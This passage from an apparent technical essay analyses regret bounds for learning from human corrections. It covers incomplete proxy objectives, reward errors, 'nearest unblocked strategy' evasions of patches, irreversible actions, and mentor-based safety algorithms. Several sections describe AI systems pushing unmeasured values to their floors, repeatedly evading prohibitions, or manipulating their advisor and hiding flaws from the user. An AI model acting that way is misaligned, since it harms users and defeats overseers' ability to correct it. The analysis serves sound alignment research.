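Even if the user names every new attribute as soon as it affects a correction, the system has to make one proposal before she names it. *Derivation:* let the adversary from the √d lower bound give the i-th new attribute a weight of size c_i instead of 1/√d. The expected loss when that attribute first comes up is then c_i, so expected regret over k new attributes is at least c_1 + c_2 + ... + c_k. Cai and colleagues' general lower bound for the cutting-plane game has the same form.

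Whether total regret stays finite therefore depends on how quickly later attributes lose importance:

| Weight of the i-th new attribute | Least expected loss after 100 attributes | After 10,000 attributes | Without end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | unlimited |
| 0.1/√i | 1.9 | 19.9 | unlimited |
| 0.1/i | 0.52 | 0.98 | unlimited |
| 0.1, then half the previous weight | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

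If w* has length at most 1, as the horizon-free theorems assume, the sum over k attributes is at most √k. If each round adds a new attribute, the sum can reach √T, as in the perceptron lower bound, but average regret can still fall to zero.

If each new attribute matters as much as the last, the length of w* grows too. With a weight of 0.1 and a new attribute every hundred rounds, expected regret after a million rounds is at least 1,000. This is an average of 0.001 per round, which never declines. The bound for coactive critiquing also grows linearly in this case. After a million rounds the length of w* is 10, so the bound on total regret is 20,000 if R = α = 1, there is no slack, and the user names every attribute immediately.

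## Do the bounds carry over to a powerful optimizer with an incomplete objective?

In the examples so far, a missing attribute could do only limited harm, because no object in the choice set was very bad on that attribute. An optimizer with more options may find objects that are, and an incomplete objective doesn't rule them out. It may even favour them, if giving up the missing attribute frees resources for the attributes it includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove conditions under which this makes the user arbitrarily worse off, and conditions under which she can prevent it by changing the objective as the system works.

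### A robot that optimizes some of the attributes

In their model, the human values L attributes of the world, and more of any of them is always better. A robot can change the world, but its proxy objective includes only J of the L attributes. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases with every attribute. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot changes the world gradually from a given starting state and eventually maximizes the proxy.

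Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. Suppose the system starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, and changes both pairs evenly:

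| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.4 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The robot passes through the best state and keeps going because the proxy is still rising. If it settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there. If one were not, the robot could reduce it further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

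How bad this is depends on the floor. In the example, utility ends at 14.1 even if diversity and well-being can be negative, because negative values also use up resources when squared. The main theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell instead covers constraints that keep loosening as an attribute falls. Suppose that for every utility level u, the possible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Then for any proxy that omits an attribute, and any u, however low, optimizing the proxy pushes utility to u or below if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The boundedness condition is also necessary for this guarantee.

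The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy value among the possible states worth at least u. From there, the robot can lower the unmentioned attribute further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy value. The resulting state has a higher proxy value than every state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. A robot that maximizes the proxy therefore ends up in a state worth less than u.

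We can derive the loss in an example with two attributes, revenue and well-being, whose sum can be at most zero. For each attribute, an amount x above zero adds x to the human's utility, and an amount x below zero subtracts 2x. The best state has zero of both and a utility of 0. If the robot maximizes revenue alone and can push well-being down to −M, it ends with M of revenue and a utility of M − 2M = −M. The human's loss is therefore M, so it grows with how far the robot can push well-being down.

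Optimizing a proxy that includes every attribute can also lead to low utility. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report a criticism by Neth that the original model considers only proxies with missing attributes. They study proxies that increase with every attribute but trade them off wrongly. If the possible attribute values are bounded, such a proxy can lower utility to a given level or below exactly when some efficient state has utility at or below that level. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. In the recommendation example, the state with 10 of revenue and none of the other attributes is efficient and has a utility of 10. Optimizing a proxy with a weight of 100 on revenue and 1 on each of the others leads close to that state, with a utility of 10.3, which is worse than the result of leaving out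 two attributes altogether. However, the regret bounds do cover wrong weights, because corrections can change them.

### Changing the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell next let the human intervene at regular intervals. Each time, she sees every state so far and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. Without further assumptions, the largest gain she can guarantee is zero, which she gets by switching the robot off immediately. If she leaves it on, it might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before she can react.

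They therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an unmentioned attribute only as far as the increase in the proxy requires. The human must also know each attribute's sensitivity, which is how much utility rises when that attribute gets slightly more of the limited resources. In the recommendation example, an attribute at level s has sensitivity 1/(2s), so the attribute at the lowest level is the most sensitive.

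If the proxy consists of the J most sensitive attributes, any small efficient step that raises the proxy also raises utility, because resources move to where they matter more. After a larger step, other attributes may have become more sensitive, so the robot must move slowly enough for the human to replace the proxy in time. The guarantee lasts until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, which can happen before the robot reaches the best state. For example, suppose J = 2 and the state has 4 each of three attributes and 7.2 of the fourth, for a utility of 19.2. If the proxy contains two of the three scarce attributes, the robot might only take resources from the third to raise it.

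To guarantee that the world reaches the best state, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot can hold all unmentioned attributes fixed, which is hard in practice when nobody has told it what they are. The human then repeatedly gives the robot a proxy made up of the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one. In the example, the first proxy could be revenue plus diversity, which change from 1 and 7 to 5 and 5. The second is engagement plus well-being, which change in the same way. Utility rises from 16 to 18 and then to 20, although each proxy mentions only two attributes. The general proof requires a smooth concave utility and a smooth convex constraint.

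The theorem gives no rate of convergence, but we can derive one for the recommendation example with L attributes instead of four. If the robot fully optimizes each proxy, it replaces the largest and smallest of the squared attributes with their average. Measure the remaining imbalance by the sum of the squared attributes' squared deviations from their mean. If the largest and smallest differ by g, averaging them reduces the imbalance by g²/2, and the imbalance was at most Lg²/4. Each proxy therefore removes at least a fraction 2/L of it. That is half for four attributes but only 2 percent for a hundred, so reducing the imbalance to 1 percent of its initial size could take up to 228 proxies. This calculation depends on the simple form of the constraint and on the human picking the right pair every time.

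### How the assumptions differ

Both theories show that repeated intervention can make up for a wrong objective, but they ask different things of the user and the system.

| | Coactive learning | Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell |
|---|---|---|
| What the human sees and knows | She sees the proposal and can find something better. She doesn't know her weights. | She sees the state of the world and knows which attributes are most sensitive in it. |
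| What persists between rounds | The system's weights. Earlier proposals don't affect the next choice set. | The state of the world. The robot learns nothing. |
| What the objective can include | All d attributes at once | At most J of the L attributes at a time |
| Range of outcomes | Attribute vectors have length at most R. | Resources limit gains, but floors can be arbitrarily low. |
| Form of correction | A better object | A new proxy, or switching the robot off |
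| What the optimizer must do | Find the exact best object under its weights | Move slowly and waste nothing, or hold unmentioned attributes fixed |
| What the theorem guarantees | A limit on total regret | Improvement over the starting state, or convergence to the best state, with no rate |

The human who changes the robot's proxy needs to know much more than a coactive user, because she has to know every attribute's sensitivity and communicate it as a new objective. The proxy is incomplete at any moment, but she can include any attribute when she needs it. Neither theory guarantees good results if the user cares about something that no objective available to the system can express.

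In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot needs only two attributes at a time because the state persists. While it adjusts revenue and diversity, engagement and well-being stay where they are. A coactive system that builds a new page of recommendations every day has no earlier state to preserve. *Derivation:* if the system measures only revenue and engagement, with positive weights on both, it sets diversity and well-being to zero. Its page is then worth at most 14.1, which is at least 5.9 less than the best page every day. With all four attributes, R is 10, ‖w*‖ is 2, and perfect corrections limit total regret to 13 · √4 · 10 · 2 = 520. The incomplete system's total regret exceeds this limit on day 89.

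Some losses also last because the state persists. If a robot reduces well-being, restoring it takes time, even when it is possible.

### How a more accurate optimizer helps

The regret proofs require an exact optimizer. With a weak one, the user's corrections can keep lengthening the weight vector without improving the proposals enough.

*Derivation:* suppose the proposal scores up to cR‖w_t‖ below the best object under the system's weights. In the perceptron proof, the product w_t·Δ_t can then be as large as cR‖w_t‖ instead of at most zero. By induction, the length of the weights after T rounds is at most 2R√T + cRT, so without slack

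```
average regret  ≤  (R‖w*‖ / α) · ( 2/√T + c )
```

With R = ‖w*‖ = 1, α = 0.5 and c = 0.05, this bound never falls below 0.1, however many corrections the user makes. If the optimizer is exact, c is zero and the bound goes to zero as the number of corrections grows.

Over a fixed choice set, more optimization power is therefore an advantage. However, more power usually also means a larger choice set.

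### How a wider range of outcomes hurts

An assistant that can only draft emails has fewer ways to do harm than one that can also send them, issue refunds and change customer records. New options like these can increase R, the largest length of an attribute vector. The bound of 13√d from Gupta and colleagues grows in proportion to R. With a hundred attributes, weights of unit length and perfect corrections, it changes as follows:

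| | R = 1 | R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible loss in one round | 2 | 2,000 |
| Upper bound on total regret | 130 | 130,000 |
| Lower bound on total regret in the worst case | 10 | 10,000 |
| Rounds that can lose more than 0.1 | 1,300 | 1,300,000 |

In both columns, the upper bound equals the loss from 65 of the worst possible rounds. The system doesn't need more of these rounds to learn what the user wants in the second column, but each one causes a thousand times as much loss. A user who can tolerate a total loss of 130 is safe in the first column, but a single proposal in the second can cause 15 times that loss.

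A better algorithm can't remove the factor R. If the adversary from the √d lower bound offers a choice between R·e_i and −R·e_i, every loss and the expected regret grow by a factor of R. Changing the units doesn't remove it either, since dividing every attribute by 1,000 multiplies the length of w* by 1,000. If attributes can fall without limit, R is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing, because the loss on the first proposal can be arbitrarily large.

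A wider range also undermines the earlier result about small omissions. If the value of everything the system fails to measure stays between −ε and ε, these omissions add at most 2ε/α to the bound on average regret. For the emails an assistant normally writes, ε might be 0.01. But an optimizer that competes for limited resources pushes the omitted attributes towards their floors, so ε has to cover the worst value it can reach. If that value is −1,000, ε must be at least 1,000 and the bound is useless. Measuring how much an omission matters in ordinary outcomes therefore doesn't show how much it will matter after optimization.

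A designer could limit the system to a small range at first and widen it after a long record without mistakes. This caps the loss while the range is small. But the worst-case bound for the whole interaction still depends on the largest range the system ever gets, because the theorems allow the losses to come late.

### Small errors in the reward

Even with a small range, a slightly wrong reward can turn the best available behaviour into the worst. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give an example with three states:

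- The common state has a reward of 0. When the system tries to leave it, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- The instrumental state has a reward of −1. The system can stay there or move on to the terminal state.
- The terminal state has a large reward M. It leads back to the common state.

Let M = 100 and ε = 0.01. The best policy always moves on and earns 0.97 per step on average. Suppose the learned reward is right except that it assigns 5 instead of −1 to the instrumental state. Under this proxy, staying there earns 5 per step and moving on earns only about 1.03. The system stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average. Any proxy value above 0.99 for the instrumental state has the same effect, so an error of 2 on a scale from −1 to 100 is enough.

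This kind of error can easily arise when a system learns from people's choices, because people often choose something for what it leads to. For example, someone who dislikes vegetables may eat them to stay healthy. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps by the rewards they expect later, a standard method for learning rewards from comparisons recovers these expectations instead of the reward. In the three-state example, if ε is small, the system then stays in the instrumental state even when M is only slightly above 1.

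The following derivation shows that repeated correction can fix this. Each policy is an object whose attributes are the shares of time it spends in each state, and the rewards are the weights. The preference perceptron starts with the weights (0, 5, 100), and the user returns the best policy whenever the system proposes a different one. Each correction lowers the weight of the instrumental state by 0.99 and raises that of the common state by 0.98. After three corrections, the system proposes the best policy and needs no further corrections.

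The system loses 1.97 per step under each of the three mistakes. Its total loss is 59 if it runs for ten steps before each correction, and 5.9 million if it runs for a million. The number of corrections is the same in both cases, so a system that acts quickly needs either faster corrections or a limit on what it can do between them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell limit the robot's speed for the same reason.

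### Does each correction lead to a new evasion?

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients practise resisting a compulsion, at first for perhaps a minute and then for longer. If the AI learns a reward for the short exercises themselves, it may repeat them forever and never cure anyone. The provider would notice and fix this, but the AI might then pursue another intermediate goal that also needs fixing.

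In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a general argument that such fixes fail one after another. In the main example, programmers tell an AI to make people happy. As the AI becomes more capable, it plans to give them heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It changes the plan to cocaine, and they penalize every prohibited drug. It then looks for a new drug that isn't on the list. Further penalties lead it to consider machines that administer heroin, then paying people to administer it, and then an advertising campaign.

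The argument assumes that the AI searches for whatever best achieves its goal, that there are too many possible strategies to list all the bad ones, and that the AI's objective doesn't fully capture what people value. If the strategy that scores best under the objective is penalized, a nearly identical one that avoids the penalty will probably score almost as well. The argument fails in tic-tac-toe because the designer can check every square.

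We can test the argument by using the regret bounds to derive a limit on evasions. We count each evasion as a round in which the system proposes something bad and the user corrects it. With a hundred attributes, unit-length vectors and α = 0.5, the total loss from all evasions is at most 13√100/0.5 = 260. If each evasion causes a loss of at least 0.5, there can be at most 520, even if an adversary chooses the available strategies. The evasions must end because strategies share attributes, so correcting one strategy changes weights that also affect the others. After enough corrections, no combination of the same hundred attributes that causes that much loss can rank highest.

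In the heroin story, by contrast, a penalty on heroin is like a separate attribute for heroin, so it contains no information about cocaine. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same distinction with a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. If its owner forbids breaking white vases, it may break a blue one next, then a red one. The post proposes that the robot treat these prohibitions as examples and infer that it shouldn't break any vases. In the linear model, this works if one of the attributes records whether any vase breaks. If there are only separate attributes for each colour, every colour needs its own correction.

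If d has no limit, the evasions can go on forever, because each new strategy can differ from the blocked ones in an attribute that has never come up before. Yudkowsky's argument also suggests that later evasions won't become much less harmful, since each new strategy achieves nearly the same result as the one it replaces. This corresponds to new attributes whose weights don't shrink, so the total loss would have no limit even if the user corrected every evasion perfectly.

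The argument therefore depends on whether a limited number of attributes can describe everything that makes a strategy bad. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a second paper by the same three researchers (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), examines a case where this is impossible. It assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A proxy that remains safe under full optimization must then contain at least D/p bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable system could bring about any particular outcome. D measures how far the required safety level is above what the system would achieve by optimizing an arbitrary objective. If the safety level is 0.5 and the arbitrary objective yields 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a million,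 the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits, whereas a hundred weights with ten binary digits each take up 1,000 bits.

The assumption that outcomes are unrelated is extreme, and Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of outcomes that share a value. They argue that such groups may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. They also prove that some proxy with little information can do better than no optimization if the optimizer's power is limited by the right amount, as in the recommendation example, where stopping halfway was best. All these results are for a fixed proxy, and the paper leaves open when continually updating the proxy can avert catastrophe.

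Patches can also create new loopholes. A comment on the LessWrong post quotes Douglas Lenat's account of Eurisko, his strategy-discovery program, which designed fleets for a naval wargame. One design let damaged warships trade places with fuel tenders behind the lines. The organizers changed the rules to make this slower, but Lenat reports that the changes introduced more loopholes than they removed. In one of the new loopholes, a damaged ship sank itself to avoid slowing down the fleet. In terms of the regret bounds, the rule change altered the choice set and made a previously irrelevant attribute important.

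One commenter replying to Yudkowsky's argument agrees that adding penalties to an explicit objective is hopeless, but doubts that sensible designers would try it. He argues that someone who wants something she can't define should build a system that doesn't maximize an explicit objective. Coactive learning avoids part of this criticism because the user never has to define what she wants. But the system still maximizes an explicit objective in every round, so the criticism still applies if that objective can't express what makes a new strategy bad.

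Greater capability can weaken the guarantee by making new attributes relevant or by increasing the range of the old ones. The bounds also assume that the system doesn't act to influence the corrections it receives, for example by hiding a flaw from the user or preventing her from changing its objective.

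## What if a mistake cannot be undone?

An employee who reads a bad draft before it goes out loses a minute, but if the assistant has already sent it, her correction may come too late. The regret bounds don't distinguish between these cases because they assume that the loss in each round is limited and that the next round starts afresh, so only the choices available in that round count.

### Options that disappear

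Suppose the email assistant also manages the mailbox, which is nearly full. It can delete the old correspondence or compress it. Deleting it is worth 0.5 to the employee today, and compressing it is worth 0.4 because it takes longer. In the next round, a customer disputes an old invoice. The best possible reply is worth 1 if the assistant still has the correspondence and 0.1 if it doesn't. Either way, the assistant finds the best reply still possible.

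| First action | Utility in round 1 | Utility in round 2 | Total utility | Ordinary regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Compress | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

Ordinary regret ranks the two actions in the wrong order. After a deletion, the benchmark in round two is the best remaining reply, even though the deletion ruled out a better one. If a thousand such disputes follow, deleting leaves the employee about 900 worse off, but the regret is still zero.

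She could instead count all later consequences as part of the utility of deleting. The loss then appears in round one, but the regret bounds don't prevent it. They allow several losses of the worst possible size, and here one is enough to cause irreversible harm.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define policy regret to count options destroyed earlier. They let the loss in each round depend on all actions so far:

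```
ordinary regret = Σ loss(own past, own action)  −  Σ loss(own past, alternative action)
policy regret   = Σ loss(own past, own action)  −  Σ loss(alternative past, alternative action)
```

In both lines, the alternative is the best sequence from some comparison class, such as always taking the same action. Ordinary regret is computed as if the player switched to the alternative but the world kept reacting to the original actions, whereas policy regret is computed as if the player had followed the alternative from the start. In the mailbox example, deleting has a policy regret of 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8.

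Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep policy regret sublinear in general. Their proof uses an adversary who knows which first action the player is most likely to take. If the player takes it, every action loses 1 in every later round. Otherwise, every action loses 0. With two actions, the player has at least a 50% chance of taking the likelier one, so the expected policy regret over 1,000 rounds is about 500 or more. The ordinary regret is zero because all actions have the same loss in each round. An algorithm can also reduce its ordinary regret by choosing actions that make all its alternatives worse.

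Policy regret is manageable if the effects of an action wear off after m rounds. Arora and colleagues have the player repeat each action for a block of rounds much longer than m, so that earlier actions affect only the beginning of each block. This turns an algorithm with ordinary regret of order √T over T rounds into one with policy regret of order T^(2/3), measured against repeating a single action. Over a million rounds, the order rises from 1,000 to 10,000. No block is long enough if an action's effects are permanent, as when correspondence is deleted and cannot be recovered.

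### Why trial and error fails

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a state a trap if reaching it makes regret grow linearly. In her example, one action earns 1 per round and the other leads to a state that earns 0 forever. A second environment swaps the two actions. An algorithm cannot tell the environments apart before its first action, so every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of them.

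Many guarantees in reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps or by dividing time into episodes. Some episodic guarantees assume that the system is reset after each episode, while others compare its performance only with what it could still have achieved from its current state. Kosoy notes that algorithms with such guarantees for broad classes of environments explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

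Coactive learning shares this weakness if the system carries out its proposals, since it learns that an action was bad only after taking it. The system needs information before it acts to avoid a trap.

### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. In each round the agent sees an input and either acts on its own or asks. If it asks, the mentor shows the action she would take, and the agent takes it. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, provided none has happened before. The product of all payoffs is therefore the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether:

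```
regret  =  (product of the mentor's payoffs)  −  (product of the agent's payoffs)
```

The agent never observes a payoff, because in reality we can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. The mentor may be imperfect, and the guarantee is relative to her performance.

In this setting, regret has to shrink to zero. The table below shows what happens over T = 10,000 rounds if the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent runs a small risk in each round.

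| Risk per round | Sum of the risks | Sum for T = 10,000 | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | √T | 100 | practically 0 |
| 1/T | 1 | 1 | 37% |
| 1/T^1.5 | 1/√T | 0.01 | 99% |

The first row would satisfy an ordinary sublinear bound, since the average risk goes to zero. The second row would satisfy a horizon-free bound, but catastrophe is still more likely than not. The agent becomes safer as the horizon grows only in the last row.

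Risk can only accumulate during a run. The designer chooses the agent's settings for a particular number of rounds, T, and an agent that will run for a million rounds has to be more cautious from the beginning than one that will run for a thousand.

### When asking rarely is not enough

In general, an agent cannot be both safe and self-sufficient. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions an agent asks its mentor grows more slowly than the number of time steps, T, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

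The proof divides the possible inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and a coin toss decides which. The other action is slightly risky, and the risk is greatest in the middle of the section. Both actions are safe at the boundaries, so an answer about one section reveals nothing about its neighbour. There are more sections than questions but fewer sections than rounds, so the agent never asks about most sections and has to guess there.

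As a worked example, suppose the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds and the proof uses about 31,600 sections. At least 97 percent of the sections get no question, so the agent is wrong in about 484,000 rounds. If the payoff changes with the input at a rate of at most 1, each mistake adds a risk of about 0.0000079 on average. These risks sum to 3.8, so the agent has only about a 2 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

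The mentor's policy in this proof has no pattern. Real mentors often follow simpler rules. For example, a supervisor might block a payment whenever its risk score exceeds a cutoff that the agent doesn't know. Plaut and colleagues also assume local generalization, which means that if the mentor's action is right for one input, using it for another input at distance r lowers the payoff by at most L·r, for some constant L. Blocking and allowing a payment are then almost equally safe near the cutoff.

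For inputs on a line, they give an algorithm that divides the line into buckets of width 1/g. The agent asks once per bucket and repeats the answer for later inputs there. After T/g rounds in the same bucket, it splits the bucket in half and asks again. If the mentor's policy consists of K stretches with a single action each, then

```
number of questions  ≤  (range of inputs + 4) · g
regret               ≤  2LKT / g²
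```

In the payment example, K is 2. With L = 1, scores between 0 and 1, a million payments and g = 20,000, the agent asks about at most 100,000 payments, or 10 percent, and its probability of avoiding catastrophe is at most one percentage point below the supervisor's. With a hundred million payments and g = 200,000, the risk limit is the same, but the limit on questions falls to 1 percent of payments. These limits hold even if an adversary chooses the scores.

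### Learning the mentor's policy

The main algorithm handles inputs with n dimensions. It combines two parts:

1. A standard learning method called Hedge gives a weight to each candidate policy and picks one at random according to the weights. The agent asks the mentor in randomly chosen rounds and lowers the weight of every candidate that disagrees with her.
2. Before following the chosen policy, the agent looks for a similar earlier input for which the mentor took the same action. If there is none, it asks.

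Hedge keeps the number of mistakes small, and searching for a similar input limits the harm from each one. If the agent takes the wrong action, the mentor took the same action for a nearby input, so by local generalization it can't be very dangerous for the current input.

The agent must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and this class must be simple enough to learn. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are also somewhat random, so that an adversary can't concentrate them on a few points. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every combination of two actions, and it is 1 for cutoffs. If an adversary can choose the inputs freely, the theorem requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of complexity that is infinite for cutoffs. Up to logarithms, regret then falls like T^(−1/(2n+1)), while the number of questions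 grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

Without local generalization, a simple mentor policy isn't enough to keep regret low. Suppose the mentor takes the usual action everywhere except in one short interval, where a single wrong action is fatal. An agent that rarely asks for help will probably never ask about an input in that interval, but over many rounds it will almost certainly receive one. Plaut and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret approaches 1 in this case too.

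If no mentor is available, the agent may still be able to abstain. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that can do so in any round, with no limit on how bad an action can be. An algorithm that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. If every input is very different from what the agent knows, it has no safe way to learn, and sublinear regret is impossible. A cautious algorithm achieves sublinear regret when inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, but the bound gets exponentially worse as the number of dimensions increases.

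### Earning reward as well

An agent can avoid every catastrophe without being useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to an agent that collects rewards in a world its actions can permanently change. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, in the states her own actions lead to. Like policy regret, this comparison counts lost options. If the mentor's first action leads to a state that earns 1 per round and the agent's leads to one that earns 0, the agent's regret over T rounds is T − 1.

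The proof links this regret to the earlier one. If an algorithm's total shortfall in avoiding catastrophe is at most ρ for every risk that satisfies local generalization, its regret in reward is at most (T + 1)ρ. The factor T + 1 arises because one early mistake can eliminate the reward from all later rounds. The average regret goes to zero because ρ does; a constant ρ would not be enough, since the bound would then grow linearly with T.

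With the settings in the paper, ρ, the average regret and the share of rounds with a question all shrink at the rate T^(−1/(2n+2)), apart from constants and logarithms. This rate falls quickly only if n is small:

| Dimensions of the input, n | After a million rounds | After a trillion rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.28 |

With ten dimensions, an agent that had run for a trillion rounds would still have asked in about a quarter of them. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, both because of this slow rate and because it needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. They suggest that starting with recorded demonstrations could greatly reduce the number of questions.

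### Delegating to an advisor

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent starts with N hypotheses, each of which specifies how the world works and how an advisor behaves. One of them must be true, and the number of states must be finite. The advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state she must have a probability above some ε of taking an action that is best in the long run.

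The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and follows the best policy under it for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters traps. If not, the agent delegates the choice to her and learns from what she does. It also discards hypotheses once their probability falls below a threshold η, because otherwise even a very unlikely hypothesis could make it delegate.

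The agent delegates a limited number of times because each delegation provides information. It delegates when the hypotheses differ on what the advisor might do, so her choice helps to tell them apart. The initial uncertainty is ln N, and each delegation reduces it by an amount of order ηε on average. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most of order ln N/(ηε).

If the agent plans h steps ahead, Kosoy's bound on total regret grows like h^(3/4), and the bound on the number of delegations grows like h^(1/4). Planning 10,000 times further ahead therefore multiplies the regret bound by 1,000 and the delegation bound by 10. The constants are large, since both bounds also grow like N^1.5, up to logarithms.

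Unlike in the guarantee of Plaut and colleagues, the agent can become much better than its advisor. If there are no traps, the advisor can choose at random and the agent still learns to act optimally. But the agent has to compute probabilities for all hypotheses, which is feasible only if there are few of them.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a variation on delegation in which the agent hands control to one of several mentors when its own estimate of future value drops too low, and occasionally at random. The agent does about as well as the best mentor starting from all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. When T is one million, the exceptions are about 10,000 steps, or 1 percent.

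Kosoy assumes that the agent observes its reward. An earlier post, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is closer to coactive learning, since only the advisor knows the reward and the agent has to infer it from her actions. But it requires a stronger condition, that she is more likely to choose the best action than any other. The post also allows for states in which she stops being reliable, for instance because the agent has manipulated her. The agent learns to avoid these states, but only if the advisor, while still reliable, treats becoming unreliable as the worst possible outcome.

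All versions assume that the advisor recognizes traps. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, a follow-up post, calls this unrealistic for humans. The assumption also rules out using the theory for an AI meant to prevent catastrophes that its advisor can't prevent.

### Approval before acting

A coactive system can avoid many irreversible mistakes if the user reviews each proposal before the system acts on it. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, users watch the robot's planned movement in a simulator because early plans can be far from what they want. If a plan would tip over a carton of eggs, the user sees this on a screen before the robot moves.

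The coactive bounds hold unchanged when proposals need approval before they are carried out. The proof by Shivaswamy and Joachims uses the object the system presents and the one the user returns, whether or not the first is carried out. The horizon-free bounds and their versions for harmful corrections also hold unchanged. But regret now measures how far the proposals fall short, not how much harm they do.

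*Derivation:* suppose the feedback is strictly α-informative and the system carries out the corrected version. The correction recovers at least a fraction α of the shortfall, so at most 1 − α of it remains. For unit-length vectors, the bound of Gupta and colleagues gives

```
loss from what the system carries out  ≤  (1 − α) · 13√d / α
```

With a hundred attributes and α = 0.5, this is 130 instead of 260. With perfect corrections it is zero, even if some proposals would have been disastrous. With α = 0.1 it is 1,170 instead of 1,300, so approval hardly helps if the user makes only small improvements and then lets the action go ahead. When an action is irreversible, she must be able to reject it outright, so the model's choice set has to include doing nothing. If she always prefers doing nothing to a harmful action, the system never takes an action that is worse than doing nothing.

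Approval protects only against mistakes that the user notices. If she doesn't read the email that admits liability before sending it, the loss is the same as if the assistant had sent it. She also has to consider later consequences. If she approves deleting the old correspondence because storage is short today, ordinary regret is zero even though the correspondence is gone.

### What approval costs

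The coactive theorems already assume that the user looks at every object, because a bad one that she skips adds slack. Requiring approval therefore adds no reviews, but each review must happen before the object takes effect. If emails are reviewed after they are sent, an employee can go through the day's emails in the evening or read only a sample. If they need approval, none is sent until she has reviewed it, which also limits how fast the system can affect the world. At one minute per review, 10,000 emails a day would need 21 people working eight hours each.

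Better proposals don't reduce this work. Under the earlier limit, at most 1,300 proposals in a million rounds, or about one in 770, fall short by more than 0.1. The limit doesn't identify which ones, so someone has to read them all. The human in Amin and colleagues' model steps in only when a proposal surprises her, but she has to watch just as closely.

The system could ask for approval only when it is unsure, as the agents with mentors do. *Derivation:* Suppose it keeps the set of all weights consistent with every correction so far, and acts without approval only if its proposal would lose at most ε under all weights in the set. If no correction was harmful, the set contains the true weights, so no action taken without approval can lose more than ε. A single harmful correction can remove the true weights from the set, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

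Under this rule, the assistant in the liability example would have asked before accepting the blame, because no correction had yet ruled out a strongly negative weight on liability. But the assistant may also ask about many proposals that turn out to be right, and the regret bounds don't limit how often it does this. If important new attributes keep coming up, it has to keep asking.

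## Has repeated correction repaired misspecified rewards in experiments?

In simulations, repeated feedback has repaired several reward functions that were badly wrong at the start. The most direct test comes from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025). Its method, preference-based reward repair, starts with a flawed, human-written reward function and learns what to add to it.

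### The repair loop

The person's reward function is the proxy. It assigns a number to each transition, meaning a state, an action and the state that follows. The true reward equals the proxy plus some unknown correction g. In each round:

1. The system trains a policy on the current reward, which in round one is the proxy itself.
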